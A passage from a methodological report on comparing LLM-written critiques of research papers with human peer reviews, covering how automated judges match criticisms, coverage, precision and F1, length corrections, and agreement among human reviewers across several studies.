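False matches also build up when researchers ask whether a criticism has any match. Suppose one of the model's criticisms has no counterpart, and the judge compares it with 20 human criticisms, slightly fewer than the average paper in this study had. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.968²⁰, or about 48%. The errors probably aren't independent, since false matches may cluster on vague criticisms, so the real chance is likely to be lower, but it will still be well above the 3.2% for a single comparison.

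The correction gives a better estimate of how many pairs match, but someone still has to read the pairs to find the false matches.

### Hand-checked matches at The Unjournal

In the Unjournal team's comparison for a few papers, an LLM judge scores each of the experts' main criticisms from 0% to 100% for how well the model's criticisms match it. Klotzbücher and colleagues count a criticism as covered if it scores at least 30%, so a weak partial match gets full credit. *Results* adds weighted coverage, which is the average of the scores. If three human criticisms scored 90%, 30% and 0%, coverage would be 67% and weighted coverage 40%.

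Weighting does not help if the judge gives a high score to a false match. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes such a case, involving a paper based on experts' forecasts. A human evaluator found an error in a unit conversion. The model objected to the wording of a question about the cost of amino acids, a problem the authors had already acknowledged. Both criticisms concern input costs, but correcting the units would not improve the wording. The judge scored the match at 90% and counted seven of the eight main criticisms as covered, or 88%. Without this pair, the figure would be 75%.

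A paper on forest regeneration had a more serious mismatch. The first human criticism was temporal leakage, meaning that the authors had trained their predictive model on information from the same period as the outcomes it was predicting. Like the leaked test data in H1, this can make a method look much better than it is. The judge paired this criticism with two about whether the results would generalise to other settings, and scored the match at 75%. The Unjournal's team thought neither captured the leakage.

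The judge's coverage figure for this paper was again 88%, yet the human experts placed the paper at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th. The Unjournal mentions two possible explanations. The model may have found nearly all the same problems but given them less weight. Or it may have missed the most important one, in which case the judge's mistake hid the most likely reason for the gap.

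Some of the judge's other matches for the forest paper looked right. In one, a human objected to including areas that had already regrown, and the model wrote of "systematic false negatives". The Unjournal's team considered these points very similar, although someone counting shared words would have missed the connection.

The judge's coverage estimate was much lower, 40%, for a meta-analysis of research on child development. The human experts asked whether a standard questionnaire was valid in India, and raised problems with clinical cut-offs and the reporting of trials. The model's criticisms were mostly about the statistics of combining studies. This looks like a real difference in what the reviewers focused on, which the judge's tendency to give too much credit would not explain. The estimate was 100% for a paper on the benefits of science, which the human and model reviews both seemed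 to criticize for neglecting risks from AI. However, the team noted that the two criticisms made somewhat different points.

The Unjournal calls all of this very preliminary, and a few cases chosen as illustrations cannot give an error rate. In both clear mistakes, though, the judge gave a high score to criticisms that shared a broad topic but made different objections. This can easily happen when the score is a single percentage, because a shared topic can raise it. Asking the judge about the target and the objection separately, as Kim and colleagues did, might have prevented both errors.

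The larger comparison by Klotzbücher and colleagues, which covers 14 papers, also has a risk of bias because GPT-5.2 Pro both wrote the model's criticisms and judged whether they matched the human ones. In April 2026 the researchers reported that people were checking the matches by hand and that early results were consistent with the automated scores. Good overall agreement would still allow errors like the one about temporal leakage, which involved only one human criticism but a very important one.

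## Coverage and precision

After deciding which criticisms match, researchers can divide the number of matches by the number of human criticisms to get coverage, or by the number of machine criticisms to get precision. In the invented example, a strict rule that requires the same objection accepts only H3 and M1 as a match, while a lenient judge would also accept H4 and M3.

| Matching rule | Matches | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
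|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | H3 and M1 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 20% |
| Lenient | H3 and M1, H4 and M3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 40% |

F1 combines the two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a model makes one criticism, and it matches one of ten human criticisms. Its precision is 100% and its coverage is 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is only 18%.

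If the model's list is used as the reference instead of the human list, coverage and precision swap values and F1 stays the same. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of data-analysis projects, calls coverage "human overlap" and notes that it is asymmetric. When a paper reports an "overlap" of 30%, readers need to know whether the denominator is the human list or the model's.

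The word "precision" comes from research on search engines, where someone has usually checked whether each result is relevant. A machine criticism that matches no human criticism may still be correct, but some of the names for these criticisms suggest they are wrong. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) calls them "false alarms", and *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) calls them "phantoms". Two people checked 200 of Jin's phantoms and found that many were legitimate.

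### Vague criticisms and one-to-one pairing

If M2 had been the vague complaint that "the evaluation is unconvincing", and a judge had matched it with H1, H2 and H3, coverage would have risen to 75%, and the model would have got credit for finding the leak and the seed problem without mentioning either.

Fichtl and colleagues ran into this problem with praise. Their method let one point match any number of others, and a single broad compliment from Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched six strengths that human reviewers had listed. They therefore measured coverage only for weaknesses, where they found the effect much smaller.

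One-to-one pairing allows each criticism only one partner. The vague M2 could then pair with H1 or H2 but not both, and M1 would still pair with H3, so coverage would be 50%. The order of pairing matters. If M2 were paired with H3 first, M1 would have no partner left and coverage would drop to 25%. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, avoids this by finding the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. *STAR-OPD* (2026), a paper on extracting structured opinions from reviews, uses it to pair a model's answers with the correct ones before calculating precision, recall and F1.

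But the vague criticism still gets one match it doesn't deserve, possibly with the paper's only fatal flaw. *MARG* (2024), which introduced a review system made up of several cooperating models, counts a machine's comment as a match only if it is at least as specific as the human one. Under this rule, "The evaluation is unconvincing" would match nothing, and coverage would go back to 25%. A more recent system, *PaperCritic* (2026), also has its judge compare how specific the two criticisms are, and warns that a long criticism can still be the less specific one.

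One-to-one pairing also rejects some good matches. In an example from *MARG*, a human asks for tests on more datasets, and the machine suggests several particular datasets in separate comments. All of these comments respond to the human's point, but only one can be paired with it, so the machine's precision falls. Human comments can also go unmatched when researchers pool several reviews. If two reviewers noticed the leaked test data, a machine comment about it could be paired with only one of theirs, unless the researchers merged the duplicates first.

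Without one-to-one pairing, the number of matched human criticisms can differ from the number of matched machine criticisms. Researchers then need the first count to calculate coverage and the second to calculate precision.

### Correcting for length

A machine can raise its coverage by writing more. Wu had Claude Opus 4.7 simulate several reviewers for each of 20 computer-architecture papers. With four simulated reviewers, the system produced an average of 38 comments per paper and covered 72% of the human ones. With ten, it produced 94 comments and covered 85%, but the number of comments that matched no human comment rose from 9 to 29 per paper, so the share with a match fell from about 76% to 69%. These figures are generous because Wu also counted a comment as a match if it took a related angle on the same issue.

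More criticisms don't always bring more coverage. Jin tested published AI review systems on 48 papers about AI safety. One system, running on Claude Opus, averaged 10.6 criticisms per paper and covered 44% of the human criticisms of rejected papers. The same system running on the older GPT-4o averaged 5.2 and covered 25%. But another system running on Claude Opus averaged 8.3 criticisms and covered only 17%.

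To compare reviewers fairly, researchers can ask how much a long list would have covered if it had been shorter. One way is to keep a random selection of the machine's criticisms and average over all possible selections. Suppose m of the machine's M criticisms match a particular human one, and the researchers keep K of them. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(M, K) possible selections, and C(M − m, K) of them contain no match. The chance that at least one match survives is therefore

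1 − C(M − m, K) / C(M, K)

In the invented example, randomly cutting the model's six criticisms to four, the number the human made, leaves H3 with a 1 − C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 1 − 5/15, or two-thirds, chance of still being matched. The other three human criticisms had no match before the cut, so the corrected coverage, averaged over all four, is 17%, down from 25%. Under the lenient rule, H3 and H4 each have a two-thirds chance of still being matched, and coverage falls from 50% to 33%.

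These corrected figures match the precision figures in the table because, with one-to-one pairing, cutting the machine's list to the length of the human's always makes expected coverage equal to precision. The correction therefore has the same weakness as precision. If the model added a seventh criticism that was correct but that the human had missed, its corrected coverage would fall, just as if it had added filler.

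A longer list makes the effect larger. If one of 36 machine criticisms matches a human point and researchers keep 11 at random, the chance of keeping the match is 11/36, or 31%. If two of the 36 match, the chance of keeping at least one is 52%, and if three match, it is 68%. Points that a machine repeats are therefore more likely to be kept than points it makes once, whatever their importance.

A random selection also ignores the order of the list. Wu's system grouped similar comments and ranked the groups by seriousness and by how many simulated reviewers had raised them. The first ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns the system had found, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. Keeping the first K criticisms would be a better test for authors who read only the top of a review, provided the machine was meant to put its main points first.

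### GPT-4 in 2023

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, then used it again to extract and match the criticisms. The overlap between GPT-4 and an individual human reviewer was 30.85% for the journals and 39.23% for ICLR, compared with 28.58% and 35.25% between two human reviewers.

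Liang and colleagues divided the number of matches by the number of GPT-4's comments, which gives what this report calls precision, not coverage. About 31% of GPT-4's comments on the journal papers matched something a particular reviewer had written. The figure rose to 58% when the comments were compared with all of a paper's human reviews together, because each comment had more chances to match.

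Coverage was much lower. GPT-4 raised 11% of the points that only one human reviewer had raised for the journals, and 15% for ICLR. For points that three or more reviewers had raised, it raised 32% and 39%. GPT-4 was better at finding problems that several people had noticed, but it still missed most of them.

Liang and colleagues also controlled for length. When they compared two humans, they used only one reviewer's first N comments, where N was the number GPT-4 had made about the same paper. Reviewers may put their most important and widely shared concerns first, so this limit could have raised the human figure slightly, although the results were similar without the limit.

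Another test checked whether GPT-4 was writing comments that could apply to almost any paper. The researchers compared its reviews with human reviews of different papers from the same journal and broad field, and the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For ICLR, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. GPT-4's matches therefore depended on the paper it was reviewing. The matching was less reliable, since people who labelled a sample of the pairs rejected about 22% of the matches the pipeline reported.

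GPT-4 could read only the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of a paper, roughly half of an average journal paper in the set, and could not see the figures. The results are useful mainly as history and as a reminder to check what "overlap" means.

### GPT-5 on the original submissions

Fichtl and colleagues made a similar comparison in August 2026, using newer models and the versions of the papers that human reviewers had seen. They took 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, 29 of them rejected, and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. All 31 had been accepted, since the journal does not publish reviews of papers it rejects. GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL reviewed every paper without web access. GPT-5.5 then split the reviews into separate points and matched them.

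GPT-5's overall scores for the ICLR papers had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the average human scores. Its scores were also much too high, averaging 6.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. Llama and Qwen both averaged 7.9, and neither model's scores correlated significantly with the human scores. Llama gave rejected papers a slightly higher average score than accepted ones.

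GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses listed in the pooled human reviews of the ICLR papers. A single human reviewer covered 27% of those listed by the paper's other reviewers. On the *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 33% for GPT-5 and 14% for a human. At both venues, GPT-5 covered about twice the share that a single human reviewer did.

GPT-5 also wrote far more than the human reviewers. Its ICLR reviews averaged about 3,400 words, against 454 for the human ones, and across the whole study GPT-5.5 extracted a median of 36 points per GPT-5 review and 11 per human review. To correct for this, Fichtl and colleagues cut each review's list of weaknesses to the average number that one human reviewer had contributed for the same paper, and averaged over all possible selections. Most of the gap disappeared, leaving all three models and the human reviewers in a narrow range, with GPT-5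 about level with the humans.

The cut from 36 to 11 in the earlier calculation roughly shows how severe this correction is, though the real cut was probably a little milder because the two medians seem to include praise as well as weaknesses. A human point that matched only one of GPT-5's criticisms would usually no longer have counted as covered. GPT-5 still did about as well as the human reviewers, which suggests that it had made many of the matching points more than once.

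Both the raw and the corrected figures are useful. Authors who read all of GPT-5's review would see about twice as many of the human reviewers' concerns as in another person's review. But they would have to read seven times as many words, and a typical GPT-5 criticism would be no more likely to match a human one.

More surprisingly, Llama and Qwen had coverage close to that of the humans after the length correction, even though their scores were almost unrelated to what humans thought of a paper. This may be partly because Llama often used stock complaints, such as asking for a more comprehensive analysis, which are more likely to match something in a human review. Still, after the correction, GPT-5's criticisms were not much closer to the human ones than the other models' were, although someone who looked only at the scores would have expected them to be.

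GPT-5.5 also labelled each weakness in the human critiques by severity. "Essential" meant a main claim would lack support unless the authors dealt with the problem, "recommended" meant fixing it would substantially improve the paper, and "minor" meant the paper would be fine either way.

| Seriousness | Human weaknesses | GPT-5 coverage | Qwen coverage | Llama coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 514 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
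| Recommended | 1,536 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Minor | 382 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All of GPT-5's figures here are below its ICLR coverage of 0.52, most likely because the table combines both venues and gives more weight to papers with many human criticisms. GPT-5 was almost four times as likely to cover an essential weakness as a minor one, which is encouraging, but it still missed more than half of the essential ones. The labels are uncertain because GPT-5.5 assigned them from the wording of the reviews without seeing the papers.

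Fichtl and colleagues tried two ways of matching the same points that take less computation. Counting shared words gave an average coverage of 0.13. Embeddings gave 0.36, almost the same as the language model's 0.37, but the embeddings and the language model often matched different pairs. Their agreement on individual matches was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between their results for each paper was 0.50. Two methods can therefore give the same average coverage but differ on which criticisms they count as found by the machine.

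Coverage can be much lower for other kinds of work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI coding tools as reviewers of instruction files, which tell AI agents how to work on a software project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about changes to these files. Each tool covered between 1.3% and 3.9% of them, and all three together covered 6.9%. A match had to raise the same concern in the same direction and include a supporting quotation, but this strict scoring alone seems unlikely to explain why coverage was so much lower than for scientific papers. Many of the human concerns were about whether a rule should exist, which a tool can hardly judge from how well the file is written.

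### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench to test new AI reviewers without needing another 469 hours of scientists' time. It uses 78 of their 82 papers. The reference for each paper contains only the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported, about ten on average. The other four papers had no criticisms that met all three criteria.

Recall on this benchmark is the share of these better human criticisms that a model covers. If two reviewers raised the same concern, it appears twice, so a model that finds it earns more credit. Kim and colleagues chose this because they reasoned that a concern several people share is probably important.

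Precision here instead means the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported, as judged by a language model in place of the scientists. A criticism can pass even if no human made it. Suppose M1, M2 and M4 in the invented example would pass, along with H1, H2 and H3 from the human's list. The model's precision would be 3 of 6, or 50%, instead of 17%. Its recall would be 1 of 3, or 33%, because the minor complaint about colours is no longer in the reference, and its F1 would be 40%.

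The difference in meaning helps explain why two leading models swap places depending on the measure:

| AI reviewer | Limit on criticisms | Average number written | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.60 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4.38 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.35 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% |

Among the twelve models tested with a limit of five, GPT-5.4 ranked first in precision but tenth in recall and F1. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked sixth in precision, second in recall and first in F1. An editor who wanted to avoid sending authors bad criticisms would choose GPT-5.4, while one who wanted to catch more of what good human reviewers catch would choose Claude Opus 4.5.

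GPT-5.4's shorter lists explain some of its lower recall. If it had written 4.38 criticisms per paper instead of 3.60, with the same average recall per criticism, its recall would have been about 32%. That would close roughly half of the gap, though the real effect would probably be smaller because later criticisms tend to add less. The rest of the gap comes from which criticisms the models made. GPT-5.4's were more likely to pass the quality test but less likely to match those of human reviewers.

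Raising the limit to 15 criticisms lifted GPT-5.4's recall to 42.3% without lowering its precision. If precision had meant matching a human criticism, as it does elsewhere, the extra criticisms might well have lowered it. The result also shows that a ranking can depend heavily on one line of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 was not given the higher limit in the published comparison, so we don't know which model would do better under it.

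The precision figures are probably too high. In the original study, scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms and 53% of Claude Opus 4.5's to be correct, significant and well supported. On the benchmark, the same two models have precisions of 88.9% and 75.5%. The papers are nearly the same, so the automated judge is probably much more lenient than the scientists were. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined its mistakes. The judge had accepted as correct 13 criticisms that two experts had rejected, and ten of those came from AI reviewers, often in confident technical language. The judge ranked these two models in the same order as the scientists did, but that does not show that scientists would endorse 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms.

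## How many criticisms human reviewers share

The model in the invented example covered 25% of the human's criticisms. That looks poor, but we can't judge it without knowing how much a second human would have covered. Suppose another expert reviews the same paper and makes three criticisms:

- J1: test data leaked into the training data
- J2: the experiments use only one dataset
- J3: the authors do not test which part of the method produces the improvement

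J1 repeats H1, so the second expert, like the model, covers one of the first expert's four criticisms. The model therefore matches the human baseline of 25%, but the second expert found the leaked test data described in H1, while the model found the missing comparison described in H3.

### Older studies of journals, grants and conferences

In 1990, Fiske and Fogg reported that two independent reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?* cites this result and asks whether journal editors should insist on more consensus. Earlier research suggested that they should not, because requiring more consensus would tend to keep out papers with controversial findings.

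Grant reviewers also disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and collected ratings and written critiques of 25 applications from 43 reviewers. They found no agreement in either the ratings or the critiques. The reviewers also didn't agree on how many points a given number of strengths and weaknesses was worth, although Pier told UW–Madison's news service that each reviewer was internally very consistent.

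The study is weaker evidence about shared criticisms than it first appears because Pier and colleagues compared the number and type of strengths and weaknesses. Two reviewers who each listed five weaknesses of the same types could seem to agree even if they shared no objections.

The applications were also all good ones that eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, show why this matters for the ratings. They measure reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

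reliability = variance between applications / (variance between applications + variance between reviewers of the same application)

If the variance between applications is 0.4 and the variance from reviewer disagreement is 0.6, reliability is 0.40. If we keep only the best applications, the variance between them might shrink to 0.05 while reviewers disagree as much as before, and reliability drops to 0.08. Erosheva and colleagues found this pattern in 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. Reliability was 0.37 or 0.43 for the full set, depending on the estimation method, but several estimates for small groups of top applications were exactly zero.

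This statistical effect does not apply to shared criticisms, because researchers count those within a single piece of work. But strong work may have fewer obvious faults that every reviewer would notice, which would also lower the overlap.

Agreement between reviewers is hard to explain. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see how agreement relates to factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Most of the associations were small.

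To test how consistent its decisions were, NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. According to the figures that Kim and colleagues cite, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees disagreed on only 26% and 23% of all the papers, because both rejected most of them. Each committee must therefore have accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Committees choosing that many at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices, so the real ones did better than chance, but Cohen's kappa works out at only about a third in both years.

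### A human baseline for criticisms

Kim and colleagues had several human and AI reviews of each paper, so they could use the same judge to compare the human reviews with each other and with the AI reviews.

| Who is compared with a human reviewer | Same target | Same target and objection |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

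An AI reviewer covered a human's criticisms about as well as a second human did, though the AI's list was about half as long. If we cut the second human's list at random to the AI's average length, it would cover only roughly 12% of the first human's criticisms. A random cut is a little unfair to the human, because the models had chosen their most significant criticisms. A better test would use each person's own top five.

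The AI reviewers often criticised the same part of the paper as a human but objected to something else. When they criticised the same part, they made the same objection in about 42% of cases (27.1 out of 64.2), compared with 59% for a second human. The format may explain some of the difference, since each AI criticism quoted several passages and could cover more of the paper.

AI reviewers covered a larger share of the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. One AI reviewer covered 36% of these, and three together covered 59%. A second human might also cover a larger share of them, so these figures should be compared with a human baseline for the same criticisms.

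The baseline has to come from the same study. Fichtl and colleagues' figure for human reviewers at *Nature Communications*, where most of Kim and colleagues' papers also appeared, was only 14%. The two studies used different papers, but they also split and matched criticisms differently, which could easily account for much of the gap between 14% and 26%.

### Pair rates and coverage

Kim and colleagues also measured the share of all possible pairs of criticisms that matched. It was 3.4% for two humans, 5.1% for a human and an AI, and 20.9% for two different AI reviewers. At first sight, the 3.4% seems inconsistent with a coverage of 25.8%.

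The difference comes from the denominators. A criticism counts as covered if it matches anything on the other list, and a typical human list offers about nine chances. In the invented example, one match among 24 pairs gives a pair rate of 4%, but coverage is 25%. When no criticism has more than one match,

coverage = pair rate × number of criticisms on the other list

For two humans, this gives 3.4% × 8.8, or about 30%, reasonably close to the reported 25.8%. The figures differ because the pair rate gives more weight to papers with long reviews, while coverage is an average over papers.

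The formula also shows that pair rates exaggerate the difference between humans and models. Two identical lists of 8.8 criticisms would have a pair rate of only 11%, while two identical lists of 4.2, the average AI length, would have a rate of 24%. The human rate is therefore about 30% of what identical lists would produce, and the AI rate about 88%. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers overlap with each other about three times as much as humans do, although the raw ratio is six. The limit of five criticisms probably inflates even the threefold figure, since reviewers who list only their main concerns are more likely to pick the same ones.

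The judge may also count too many pairs as matches. It counted 13.5% of the pairs within a single AI review as the same criticism, after correction, and 6.0% of those within a single human review. A list of separate criticisms should contain few repeats, so either reviewers repeat themselves quite often or the judge accepts points that are merely related. But there is some evidence, independent of the judge, that AI reviewers repeat one another. Of the 260 comments scientists made about weaknesses of the AI reviews, 28 complained that the three reviews were redundant.

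### Why equal coverage does not make reviewers interchangeable

If three AI reviewers each covered 27.1% of a human's criticisms independently, together they would cover 1 − 0.729³, or 61%. They actually covered 46.3%. Some of this shortfall would occur with human reviewers too, because some faults are easy for anyone to notice. The rest presumably comes from the models finding the same things as each other.

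Kim and colleagues used the 53 papers with three reviews of each kind to examine what this would mean for a panel of three reviewers.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one reviewer, and correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
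| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

By this measure, authors lost almost nothing when an AI reviewer replaced one human, and they had less to read. When AI reviewers replaced all three humans, the number of good criticisms found by only one reviewer fell by more than half. An editor who looked only at the coverage of a single AI reviewer would not know to expect this drop.

Kim and colleagues describe the 3.1 and 11.5 as numbers of distinct issues, which overstates the difference because these counts leave out every problem that more than one reviewer raised. If each shared problem appears in two or three of the reviews, the three AI reviewers raised between six and eight different problems per paper, and the three humans between 16 and 19. The humans still raised more than twice as many, although they had no limit on the length of their lists.

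### Which human critique to use

When a paper has two or more human reviews, researchers have to decide what the model should match, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose the invented paper's authors had in fact tested each part of their method, and the editor agrees with them that J3 is mistaken.

| Reference | Criticisms in it | Model's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4 | 25% |
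| Second expert | 3 | 33% |
| Both experts, with duplicates merged | 6 | 33% |
| Only criticisms that both experts raised | 1 | 0% |
| Whichever expert the model matches best | 3 | 33% |
| Both experts, with duplicates merged and J3 removed | 5 | 40% |

Comparing a model's critique with one reviewer's is simple, but the result depends heavily on who that reviewer is. A model can miss everything a statistics specialist wrote and still find most of what a subject specialist would have written.

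Pooling the human reviews gives the model credit for matching any reviewer. It also sets a standard that no individual reviewer meets, so human reviewers have to be compared with the same kind of pool. Researchers must leave each reviewer's own review out of that pool, as Fichtl and colleagues did, or all reviewers would match themselves. Even pooled reviews miss a lot. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, sorted the comments in human reviews of 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into 23 categories. One reviewer covered about five categories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered about nine.

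The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* uses "consensus critiques", which focus on problems raised by several evaluators, especially where the paper's authors and the evaluation managers agreed. This should remove many personal preferences and mistakes, and it rewards a model for finding problems that experts widely notice. It may also make the model look better than it is, since Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better at raising points that several humans had raised than points that only one had.

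A consensus list leaves out any problem that only one person was expert enough to spot. If the second expert had missed the leaked test data, the paper's fatal flaw would not be in the reference. The lists are also short, so on a paper with three consensus critiques, a single doubtful match changes coverage by 33 percentage points. Someone also has to decide what the consensus is, and for the first 14 papers one person did this alone.

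Li and colleagues chose the best-matching reviewer, a method they call Max-Recall. They calculate the model's coverage of each human review separately and keep the highest figure:

Max-Recall = max over reviewers k of (criticisms by k that the model covers / all criticisms by k)

They argue that it is impractical to expect one review to contain everything several people said, and that a good AI review should agree closely with at least one expert. Scoring a model against the reviewer it matches best avoids penalising it for agreeing with one reasonable person over another. But the score also tends to rise by chance as reviewers are added. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of covering any given criticism, independently, and each reviewer makes four. Its expected Max-Recall is 43% with three reviewers and 51% with five, although the model is no better.

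Short reviews make this worse. If a third expert had written only that the discussion of related work was thin, M6 would match that criticism and the model's Max-Recall would rise to 100%, even though the model missed the leak that both other experts found.

GPT-5.2's 42% coverage in Li and colleagues' test is a Max-Recall figure, which uses only the reviewer it covered best on each paper. Each paper had three to five reviews, so its coverage of a typical reviewer was probably well below 42%. Li and colleagues published no comparable figure for humans. Their precision counts a match with any reviewer, so the recall and precision in their F1 score use different references.

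Deng and colleagues instead tried to clean up the human comments used as the reference. They merged comments that made the same point, keeping only the longest correct version. When a reviewer disagreed with another reviewer or with the paper's authors, they used the meta-review (the summary written by the person overseeing the reviews) to decide who was right, and dropped the other opinion. Language models carried out most of these steps. Deng and colleagues also scored a model only in categories where at least one human commented, so that it didn't lose marks for raising a subject the humans ignored.

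This rewards agreement with criticisms that survived a dispute, or that nobody disputed. The reference can therefore include false criticisms that the authors didn't dispute, and omit correct ones if the meta-reviewer wrongly sided with the authors. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-review is only a coarse guide. Skipping categories can also hide errors. If neither expert had commented on reproducibility, the model in the invented example would no longer lose marks for M4, which may well be correct, or for M5, which is false.

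### Omissions and contradictions

Someone might object that if two experts share only a quarter of their criticisms, there is no human standard for machine critique to match, so the comparison is pointless.

Measuring agreement by the overlap between reviewers' lists treats an omission as a disagreement. An expert who doesn't mention that the experiments use only one dataset wouldn't necessarily defend that choice. If two reviewers each list an average of 8.8 criticisms, chosen at random from the same set of valid ones, the expected overlap is 8.8 divided by the size of the set. An overlap of 25.8% therefore implies a set of about 34. The two could agree about all 34 and still have mostly different lists. The true number would be higher if some faults are easier to notice than others, because reviewers would then overlap more than random choice predicts.

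Reviewers seem to contradict each other much less often than they omit points that others raise. Deng and colleagues identified an incorrect opinion through a conflict between reviewers in only 7.6% of reviews. When they merged duplicates, 134,800 opinions became 115,900 groups, so at most 28% of the opinions could have shared a group with another. This suggests that reviewers mostly write about different things. Conflicts between reviewers and authors led Deng and colleagues to mark something as incorrect far more often, in 37% of reviews. Most of these disputes arose because reviewers misunderstood the paper or missed a detail.

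Low overlap between human reviewers makes 100% coverage an unreasonable target for a model. Coverage is still meaningful, because a model that leaves out a correct human criticism has missed something, even if a second human missed it too.

Some omissions do reflect a difference of opinion. The first expert may have noticed the single dataset and thought it adequate. Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that researchers who treat low agreement as damning overlook legitimate disagreement between experts. *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, similarly argues that some disagreement is even desirable because no reviewer can know a whole field. A list of criticisms rarely records what a reviewer considered and decided not to mention, so matching criticisms cannot separate differences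 of opinion from oversights.

The objection is much stronger where reviewers contradict each other. If one reviewer says the method is new and another says it copies earlier work, a pooled reference contains both claims, and a model will match one of them whichever side it takes.

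## Priorities and severity

Two reviewers can list the same faults and still give authors very different advice. Suppose another model reviewed the invented paper and found all four of the human's faults, but opened with three paragraphs on the colours in Figure 2 and mentioned the leaked test data in its last line, as a small point to clarify. The review's coverage would be 100%, but authors who followed it would start with the figure and might never deal with the leak.

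A review has the wrong priorities if it puts a trivial fault first and dwells on it. It misjudges severity if it treats a fatal flaw as a small one. A reviewer can make either mistake without the other. A reviewer who works through a paper page by page may open with a typo but say plainly that it is only a typo. Another may put a fatal flaw first but never say that it undermines the main result.

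### What reviewers dwell on

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, measured priorities by counting what reviewers' comments are about. They labelled each strength or weakness with a target and an aspect. The target is the part of the paper discussed: the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments, conclusion or the paper as a whole. (Kim and colleagues use "target" more narrowly, for a particular figure or claim.) The aspect is the standard the reviewer applies: impact, novelty, clarity, validity or nothing specific. The shares of comments with each label form a focus distribution.

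In the invented example, three of the human's four criticisms are about the experiments (75%) and one is about presentation (25%). Of the model's six, four could count as about the experiments (67%), one is about presentation and one is about prior research (17% each). The two distributions look fairly similar, although the reviewers share only one criticism. H1 and M2 have the same two labels, experiments and validity, but leaked test data and the lack of a second dataset are different problems.

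The human comments came from 676 rejected ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2024. Shin and colleagues left accepted papers out of the main test because their authors had revised the public versions after review. A language model extracted the strengths and weaknesses from each paper's meta-review and added details from the individual reviews, producing 3,657 comments. These comments therefore reflect what the meta-reviewer thought important, which suits a study of priorities. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned the target and aspect labels. On a sample of 327 comments, it agreed with the researchers' labels at a kappa of 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects.

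Eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the same papers. All eight were released in 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current models. Like the human reviewers, the eight models mostly criticised methods and experiments, and mostly on grounds of validity. But they focused more on validity and rarely criticised a paper's novelty, which the human reviewers did regularly.

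Shares can mislead when one reviewer writes much more than another. A model that makes two criticisms of novelty in a list of 20 has half the novelty share of a human who makes two in a list of ten. List length probably doesn't explain the difference here, because the human reviews averaged about 3.6 weaknesses per paper and the models' about four. The models did write far more praise, listing about as many strengths as weaknesses even though all the papers had been rejected. The human reviews contained about twice as many weaknesses as strengths. The prompt may have encouraged the models' praise, since its template had three placeholders for strengths and three for weaknesses.

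To put a number on the difference between two focus distributions, Shin and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

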